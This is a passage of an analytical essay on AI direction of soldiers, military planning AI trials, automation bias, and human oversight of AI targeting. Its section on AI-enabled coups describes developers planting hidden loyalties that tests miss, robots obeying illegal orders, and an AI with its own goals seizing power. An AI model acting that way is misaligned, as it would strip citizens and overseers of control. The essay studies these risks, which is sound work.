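A soldier under machine direction can still refuse an order, but he may know too little to tell when he should, like a gun crew whose computer picks the targets. An AI could put infantry soldiers in the same position by dividing an attack into small tasks. One soldier might block a road and another cut the power without either knowing what the operation was for. For soldiers to keep their duty to refuse, the AI's orders have to include enough of the purpose for them to judge it.

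A machine that controls a soldier's body leaves him no choice about whether to fire. Even if he objects, it can bend his finger to pull the trigger.

### Forces that never refuse

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders also protects a country from its own rulers. Heyns warned in 2013 that states could use armed robots to put down demonstrations and terrorise their populations. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their decisions, and that any of these people may refuse. If AI systems replaced them, a ruler would no longer need their agreement.

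Davidson and his co-authors describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could openly have the machines built to obey him. A developer could give them a hidden loyalty that tests fail to find. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize them, or a small group could secretly build a robot force of its own. A coup by any of these methods would not require control of the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

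The first route can begin without a conspiracy. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots that can replace its soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, part of the robots' training inclines them to obey it.

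Judging by past cases, soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a real but unreliable check. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders took his army into the city, and soldiers killed a large number of civilians. The check also fails when soldiers support a coup, and soldiers have carried out most coups.

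A supporter of military AI could therefore argue that machines loyal to the constitution would protect a country better than soldiers do. Davidson and his co-authors partly agree, because they want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. But they doubt that such AI will be easy to design. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to decide which to believe. So they also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to take power.

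Some critics dispute who would benefit from such a coup. In a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that people who seized power with AI would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it might then take power from them. The report also allows for this possibility, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely it is, and in either case the danger comes from removing the people who could have refused to take part.

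The report is about AI far more capable than today's, in robots that replace soldiers completely. An army of human soldiers directed by AI would be less dangerous than an army of robots, because the ruler would still need the soldiers to act. But whoever controlled a central AI would control much of what each squad knew, and could tell one squad that terrorists had seized the parliament and another that the crowd outside was armed. In the villages near Kafr Qasim, the commanders who held fire could see for themselves that the people coming home were farmers. Soldiers who see the world mainly through a headset might not learn in time that they had been told something false.

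### Which uses the arguments count against

Only the consent argument is limited to bodily control. The other four also count against machine direction, to different degrees, and none of them rules out rescue.

| Argument | An AI gives soldiers orders | A machine moves soldiers to fight | A machine carries an unconscious soldier to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement | Against, if the AI decides on attacks | Against | No objection, because the suit attacks nobody |
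| Dignity | Against, but less strongly for the soldier than for the people attacked | Strongly against | No objection, because the suit moves him for his own sake |
| Consent | Little objection, because the soldier can refuse each order | Strongly against | Acceptable if he agreed to it beforehand |
| Duty to refuse | Against, if orders hide their purpose | Strongly against | No objection, because he has no order to refuse |
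| Political power | Against, if a few people control the AI | Strongly against | No objection, if the suit can do nothing else |

The legal argument allows a good deal of machine direction. A supply convoy's driver can let an AI choose the road, for example, without giving up any judgement about whom to attack. The dignity argument rules out more, because the road may be mined, and anyone who believes that a machine should never decide to risk soldiers' lives has to object to an AI choosing the route as well as the targets.

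The hardest condition for rescue to meet is the political one. A suit strong enough to carry an unconscious soldier could also march a conscious one somewhere he had refused to go. If one network controlled thousands of these suits, whoever ran it could move an army against its will. An army that wanted the suits only for rescue could prevent this by letting each unit's medic start and stop them and giving headquarters no way to move them.

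## Whether an AI or a soldier judges the battlefield better

The duty to put an AI in command and Heller's standard for autonomous weapons both depend on how a machine's judgement compares with a soldier's. Settling that requires comparing how well machines and soldiers work out what is happening around them.

This ability is called situational awareness. In 1995 the American engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A sentry who notices a van has reached the first level. She reaches the second when she realises it has passed the turning local drivers take, and the third when she predicts it will hit her barrier in 20 seconds. A mistake usually carries over from one level to the next, so a sentry who misses the van cannot predict where it will go.

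### What the AI has and what the soldier has

At the first level, a central AI receives far more information than a soldier, and it can store every picture. A soldier sees from only one place, walls block her view, and people under fire often notice only the threat in front of them. But she can also feel a floorboard give way, smell gas and hear someone whispering behind a door. An army could add microphones and gas detectors to her equipment, though each one adds weight, drains the battery and may break.

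Understanding depends more on background knowledge. A man carrying a metal tube across a yard may have a mortar or a drainpipe. Software can compare the tube with thousands of images, while a soldier who has patrolled the village for months may recognise the man as the plumber. A soldier who arrived yesterday doesn't know the village, and might do better with an AI that had stored every earlier patrol's reports.

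Software can calculate where a shell will land or when an aircraft will run out of fuel much faster than any person. Predicting what a frightened man will do when he reaches into his jacket is a different problem. Soldiers judge by his face, voice and posture, and they often get it wrong, especially with strangers whose language they do not speak. Experience of people is an advantage, but people under pressure can also misread plain facts, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

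### Recognising surrender

Surrender tests all three levels at once. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly shows an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that it covers everyone the attacker should recognise as out of the fight, even if the attacker fails to do so.

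A machine would have to detect a man's raised hands, perhaps through smoke, and then work out whether he was surrendering, waving to someone behind him or about to throw something, and whether he was likely to stay where he was. A man lying still is harder to judge, because he may be unconscious or waiting with a rifle under his body. Soldiers face the same uncertainty, but they can shout at him to show his hands and watch what he does. To do the same, a machine would need a loudspeaker, the right language and some way to judge his response.

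Heller's point about white flags covers the easy cases, such as a man standing in the open with his hands up. Umbrello and Wood argue that other cases also depend on the person's circumstances. They imagine a column of tanks meeting Iraqi soldiers on foot in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and no means of calling for help. Umbrello and Wood think they are effectively out of the fight. But if infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis could kill some of those infantry and are no longer protected.

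A camera pointed at the Iraqis would record the same image in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a machine would need data on which friendly forces were nearby and what the enemy's weapons could do to them. That might favour a central AI, which could have every friendly unit's position, over a soldier who cannot see past the next dune. Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree about when someone is powerless, and their reading protects more soldiers than armies usually assume are protected. Even on a narrower reading, a machine that could recognise only raised hands would miss the wounded.

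### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force directly compared how well people and software plan, though not how well they read other people. It held three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The people were battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons. Software developers built AI tools for them and tested the tools on simulated problems.

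In the June trial, AI cut the average decision time to about a seventh, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. In July, the battle managers had to choose the best available weapon for each target. People using their usual methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed.

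Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the trials, told reporters that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* cites infrared-guided weapons that did not suit the weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor. An officer in a hurry might approve such a plan because everything else in it looked right.

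The July tools were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Because they produced many more plans, they also produced many more bad ones. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read the 300 or so for a single problem. The tools ranked their solutions so that nobody had to read them all, but a battle manager who relied on the ranking would almost certainly miss a good option near the bottom of the list.

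The variety also had benefits. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft. The trial made him consider a satellite, which could do the job without endangering a crew. He said he had not been trained to make full use of other services' equipment.

In the third trial, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and that 48 percent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

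Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because the higher one is for the best of several tools, while the lower one describes typical human performance. The best human planners may have done much better than 48 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

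People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. People often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the best tool had first reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so the 97 percent was partly due to the people who prepared the data.

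The Air Force, which was running the trials to develop tools it hoped to use, also scored the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The evaluators judged whether plans were "viable", but no enemy tried to defeat them. Weather had caused problems for the software in July, but the September simulation could not fully represent it. The organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

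The September result is still impressive. Software planned from unfamiliar material faster than trained people and with fewer mistakes, and a staff facing a sudden crisis would want that help. But the result is much weaker evidence that software could run a battle. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing options was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97 percent of the time and made independent errors, it would complete the whole process without error only about 67 percent of the time (0.97^13). People could catch some of those errors by checking the work between steps, but that would use up some of the time saved.

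### Newer trials and a claim from combat

The Air Force began to link the steps in May 2026 with its next experiment, MASH, which joined three kinds of tool. One company's software might identify what forces could do about a target, another's might choose the weapon, and a third's might plan the support. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team also had a week's practice by then, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

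The service members at MASH used the tools, judged them, and gave feedback to the developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but it makes the service members less independent as judges of the result. When DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still going on and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions.

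Another DASH followed in the summer. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that its scenarios included problems of geography and supply, and that the rules of engagement changed while people were working. These conditions are more realistic, but the Air Force's account gives no new figure for how many plans were sound. Ohlund said future trials would present problems with no perfect answer. Such problems will be harder to score, because experts may disagree about which plan is best.

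Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury, the 2026 American operation against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). A commander's account of real combat deserves attention because a simulation cannot reproduce an enemy's efforts to survive. But we can't tell how many aircraft the tool saved without knowing how many the command would have lost otherwise.

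### What happened in the Army's wargames

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College that went less well. Both used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. In the first, Donovan ran GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

On 18 July 2025, a team of staff officers in a Pacific wargame asked the AI system Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say this deference, a case of automation bias, delayed the corrections and nearly made the team lose.

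The other exercise, on 1 July, was about a Chinese cyber-attack. Army strategists in training had to propose an American response, and their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first one. But the instructor noticed that neither the strategists nor the AI had considered Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can extend patterns from its training data, but that its design prevents it from reasoning about a situation that has no precedent.

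The exercise does not support such a strong conclusion. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the human students missed it too. The instructor was drawing on long experience with the same exercise. The episode does show that an AI given the same incomplete information as its users may overlook the same things, so a soldier who asks it for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats her own mistake.

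Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They do not report how a team without AI did, and newer models might have caught the resource limits. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a more favourable result from another Army exercise, a November 2025 wargame in which AI helped novice planners at the Command and General Staff College produce more and apply doctrine more deeply. But helping novices is easier than outperforming experienced officers. Even Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, which argues for wider use of such tools, says that AI wargaming has so far produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide what the armed forces adopt.

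### From a staff plan to a room

All these trials tested AI that helps a staff, and their results do not carry over to an AI that steers one soldier through a house. Suppose a headset tells a soldier where to step and whom to shoot as she enters a room. The floor plan shows a door on the left, but the family has pushed a wardrobe in front of it. Smoke hides half the room, and the figure behind the sofa may be a gunman or a boy. She has perhaps two seconds to act. The July software took about eight seconds to produce its ten plans, which was very fast for a staff but would be too slow for her.

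The staff tools also started from organised data, with targets, weapons and distances already in a form software could use. In the room, most of the task is producing that data. Before an AI could rank the soldier's options, it would have to identify the figure behind the sofa from shaky camera footage. That is a problem at Endsley's first level, while the DASH tools mostly began at the second and third.

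A staff can also reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it. If the headset marks the boy as a gunman, the soldier may have no time to disagree, and if a machine is moving her arm, she may have no chance to. An error rate that is acceptable in staff planning might therefore be unacceptable for a soldier in the room.

None of this shows that an AI would do worse than the soldier. Tired and frightened people also shoot the wrong person in dark rooms. An army could compare the two by filling a house with smoke and furniture, hiring actors to play gunmen, families and wounded enemies, and sending in soldiers with and without the AI. It would have to count both how often each group shot someone they should have spared and how many of the soldiers "died". People who do not know which group they are scoring should judge the recordings.

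### When the link drops

A central AI also has to reach the soldier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the radio link is up for any one decision with probability 0.95, that each decision is independent of the others, and that crossing a village takes 40 decisions. Then:

chance that the link never drops = 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The soldier would get through the village without an interruption only about 13 percent of the time, even though the link would work for 38 of the 40 decisions on average. For a 90 percent chance of no interruption, the link would have to work about 99.7 percent of the time.

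Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A hill or a jammer may cut the link for minutes, so a soldier would lose several instructions in a row. In the extreme case, the link is either up for the whole crossing or down for all of it. Then 95 soldiers in 100 would cross without interruption, and the other five would have no guidance. The average number of lost instructions is the same as with independent failures, but a soldier who loses one instruction can usually wait for the next, while a soldier who loses all 40 has to know how to cross a village alone.

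A trained soldier who takes directions from a machine can carry on when an instruction is lost. If a central AI is moving her body through a suit, a lost instruction could leave her with one foot in the air, so software in the suit would have to take over at once.

### A hundred errors or one

In a second invented example, a hundred soldiers each make the same kind of decision, and each gets it wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. A single AI deciding for all of them would be wrong 2 percent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds of decisions, the soldiers would make about 5,000 errors. The AI would be wrong in about 20 rounds, but each time it would mislead all hundred soldiers, making about 2,000 errors in total.

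The AI is clearly better by that count, but the soldiers' errors are spread out. In a typical round about five of them are wrong, and more than ten are wrong only about 1 percent of the time. The chance that all hundred err together is 0.05¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. With the AI, that chance is 2 percent in every round. Over 50 rounds, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

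Whether the AI's errors or the soldiers' errors are worse depends on their consequences. If each error wastes a little time or ammunition, the army should prefer the AI because it makes fewer. If the company can survive ten soldiers walking into a minefield but not a hundred, the soldiers' own judgement is safer because one AI error could send a hundred in at once, even though more soldiers will make mistakes over the year.

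The example overstates both how independent soldiers' errors are and how uniform a central AI's errors would be. Soldiers share training, maps and rumours, so their errors often coincide, and a human general can also send everyone into the same ambush. A central AI would give different soldiers different instructions, and might be wrong about only some of them. Still, one software flaw can do a lot of damage. Ohlund said of the July trial that a single fix to one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, which means that one flaw caused roughly two-thirds of its bad recommendations. But programmers can correct such a flaw for everyone at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

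### Jamming, deception and hacking

Both calculations treat failures as accidents, but an enemy will try to cause them. A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise, and an enemy would turn it on during an attack, when soldiers most needed instructions. Attacks on electronics can come very early in a war. Defense Daily's *At Outset Of Epic Fury, Space Force Used Electronic Weapon System* reports that American personnel used an electromagnetic weapon against an adversary within hours of the operation's start.

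Jamming can also prevent people from checking what an AI tells them. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with an invented scene in which an AI reports a drone swarm over the Baltic and recommends firing. The officer on duty wants a unit on the ground to look first, but she cannot reach one because the enemy is jamming the whole area. In a real war, jamming may likewise leave an AI with enough data to recommend an attack but its operators without enough to question it.

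An enemy can leave the link working and feed false information through it, using inflatable tanks, false navigation signals or reports from a captured headset. A central AI has some protection against small deceptions because, unlike a soldier on her own, it can compare one headset's report with a drone's picture of the same street. But if the enemy corrupts a source that the whole system relies on, such as the map of friendly positions, every soldier gets the same wrong information.

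An error rate from a trial may be a poor guide to war because an enemy can cause errors deliberately. If software misreads one ordinary image in 50, the Air Force will measure an average error rate of 2 percent in tests. But an enemy who discovers which pattern causes the mistake can paint it on every truck. The DASH software worked from data that people had checked beforehand, so we can learn little from the trials about how it would handle data that an enemy had chosen.

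Hacking gives the enemy the most control. Digital signatures can let a headset confirm where a message came from and reject orders forged from outside. They do not help if the intruder is inside the central system, because the intruder's orders then carry valid signatures. A soldier who gets a strange order may still ask why or look for herself, but a suit that moves her body would carry it out unless its own software could block the order.

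### Software carried by each soldier

The usual answer to these dangers is to run the software on equipment the soldier carries. A computer in her vest could read her camera, microphone and position and advise her without a communications link, so jamming would not stop it. Its data would also travel a shorter distance, which would save time when she has two seconds to act in a doorway. A hacker who took over one vest's computer would not automatically control the others.

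A local system would have to run on a battery, so it would probably use a smaller and weaker model than one in a data centre. It would also have less information. If a friendly squad entered the same house by the back door, a central system with a good link could warn the soldier, while her own software might classify the first armed figure in the corridor as an enemy. Local control therefore avoids errors caused by a lost link but adds errors caused by missing information. Short-range radio between nearby soldiers would restore some of that information, but the enemy could jam that too.

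Vests running the same program would share its flaws, as identical suits would, but they would receive different pictures. A fault triggered by fog would affect only the soldiers in the fog, but one triggered by a type of enemy uniform could appear in every vest on the same day. An army could reduce this risk by giving units software from different suppliers. The MASH experiment suggests that this is practical, since the Air Force's research laboratory built a program that let different companies' tools exchange data. However, different suppliers may train their models on much the same images, so the models could share a mistake without sharing any code.

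The army would also have to expect to lose some of the vests. An enemy who took one from a dead soldier could feed it pictures until one caused a mistake, and then use that picture against everyone who carried the same software.

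## Whether a human in the loop restrains a machine in practice

An army that knows its software can be wrong, jammed or fooled usually puts a person in the loop to catch mistakes. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

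Suppose an officer approves all 500 targets that a machine proposes in a week. The log would look the same whether he checked each target and found it sound or just pressed the button 500 times. If he only pressed the button, his approval delayed the attacks slightly but did not change which targets the army attacked.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer restrains a machine only if he would reject a bad proposal. For that he needs several things, and campaigners who demand "meaningful human control" ask for most of them:

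- information that does not come from the machine's own summary
- enough time to look at it
- the competence to recognise a mistake
- the authority to say no without being punished for it
- a default that is safe if he does not answer

Having more of one of these does not make up for lacking another. An expert with three hours cannot tell that a photograph is ten years old if the software shows him neither the date nor a newer picture.

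A weapon's default behavior is the easiest factor to overlook. If the operator is asleep, confused or cut off, a weapon that needs approval won't attack, but one that fires unless stopped will. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that humans initiate those actions today, and it warns against relying too much on AI output. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a person who only monitors has to notice a problem and act before the machine does.

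### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and climbed towards it. Some of the crew took it for an attacking fighter, and the ship fired about seven minutes after takeoff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. They treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion (the opposite of automation bias), in which people discard a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

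The captain had the authority to hold fire, and the ship would not have fired without his order. The correct information was on board, but the crew lacked time and calm. Human control made the outcome worse in this case, so an army should not assume that a person who overrules a machine is correcting it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen, after the software mistook both aircraft for missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures: the software made the initial error, the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, and the operators' organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

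The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and thought a missile was coming at them. To hold fire, they would have had to doubt the machine that supplied most of what they knew. Waiting was not a safe default either, because a real missile might have killed them.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Software can produce proposals faster than people can check them. If one reviewer receives 180 proposals an hour, he has 20 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a name and glance at a picture, but not to open the original intelligence or compare it with a recent satellite image. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 180 proposals an hour would need 30 reviewers.

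The best-known report about military AI also describes checks of about 20 seconds. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), an anonymous source says that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

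According to Ynetnews, the military approved the extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was right 90 percent of the time. At that rate, 18 of every 180 proposals would be wrong. Checking that the target is male would catch few of these errors, since most people the software mistook for militants would presumably also be men.

The Israeli military denies this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, but that requirement is not evidence of how long they spent doing so. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a person review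 every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims in this dispute unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software analyses the data first, but they differ on how much checking follows.

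Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the story that analysts spent a few seconds reviewing each name was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any analyst saw a name. Even an analyst who spent an hour on each file would have applied a threshold that let many doubtful cases through.

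### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials want to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The fullest account comes from anonymous officials involved in the investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

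The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images suggest that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

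US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. The officials said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The officials blame over-reliance on AI, but also the old intelligence, the rush to prepare targets and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, none of the reporting establishes that an AI independently chose the school, and the head of Central Command says people kept the final decision. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, even the more limited claim that over-reliance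 contributed rests on unnamed sources.

If their account is right, the Minab strike had many people in the loop. A target normally passes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches anything. Each of them could assume that someone else, or the software, had checked the site. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The default was also unsafe, because the site would stay listed as a military target until somebody corrected the record.

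Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. These reviews had become routine but were not required, and nobody knows whether a review would have identified the school.

The pace was partly a choice. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Checking each of 1,000 targets for an extra half hour would take 500 hours, about a month's work for three people. Planners assessing a building can often get that time by starting earlier, unlike a crew facing a missile.

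### Experiments on automation bias

Real strikes rarely show what the reviewer would have decided without the machine. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

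When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it.

But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, about what they would have scored by guessing. If they were guessing, they had little reason to prefer their own answers to anyone else's.

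Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

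The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 percent), whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Testing made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging because an army can tell its reviewers how well a tool has performed in tests.

The comparison has weaknesses. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, so the cadets had better reason to trust themselves. The gap remained, though, when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The two groups also took part three years apart. The cadets were students doing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, not officers who had used the same tool every day for months.

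Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is hard to interpret because the trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The paper describes the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, but there were 516 for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519).

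Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in practice, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer looking at a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, the kind that staff reportedly made before the Minab strike.

More time alone does not solve the problem. In the Pacific wargame at the US Army War College, the officers had far longer than ten seconds, yet they took half an hour to notice that the AI's plan ignored resource limits.

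### What monitoring does to attention and skill

A machine that is nearly always right is harder to supervise than one that often fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has checked 300 proposals and found no errors has good evidence that checking the next one would waste effort. If software makes one error in 1,000 proposals and a reviewer sees 180 an hour, he will see an error about once every five and a half hours.

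People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was trying to explain why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour, even though they had no other task.

Skill fades more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, with less practice to prepare for them. A 2025 study of doctors at four Polish clinics offers some evidence from medicine. The clinics had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent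 before its introduction. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

The same could happen to targeting analysts. Someone who has built target files from raw intelligence knows which photograph should be in a file and will notice if it is missing, but someone who has only approved finished files may not. An army that tests its reviewers in their first month could therefore get a much better result than it would two years later.

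### How to make the check real

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and reply that armies have designed the reviewer's job badly. Commanders can make many of the decisions before they switch a system on, when they have hours instead of seconds. For example, they might allow it to propose only tanks as targets, in one valley, until noon. The operator of a gun that shoots down rockets has almost no time to think about each shot, but whoever set it up had time to decide where it must not fire.

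Limits on duration are useful because facts change. An army could also put a time limit on its intelligence, so that a site's military classification lapses unless someone confirms it with a recent image. The Minab site's classification would then probably have lapsed years before the war, even if nobody had noticed the football pitch.

Armies can also slow the machine down to the speed of its reviewers:

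maximum proposals per hour = reviewers × 60 / minutes per check

Four reviewers who need ten minutes for each check could handle 24 proposals an hour, and the software would hold back the rest. Such a cap would be fatal against incoming missiles. It would usually do little harm when the targets are bridges, depots and headquarters, since they will still be there tomorrow. An enemy without a cap would hit more targets in the first few days, and a commander who feared losing the war in those days would be tempted to lift his own cap.

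The way software presents a proposal matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. For example, the reviewer could classify the site from the raw images before seeing the machine's answer, much as the participants did with the aircraft.

More software may also help. The Los Angeles Times reports that after Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. NDTV reports that targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps, so that a person can look into any mismatch. Such checks cost little and don't become less thorough with repetition. But staff may expect them to catch everything, a mistake reportedly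 made with Maven before the strike.

To find out whether reviewers add any judgement, an army can start by counting how often they overrule the machine. If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and *w* the share of sound proposals that they reject by mistake, then:

overrule rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

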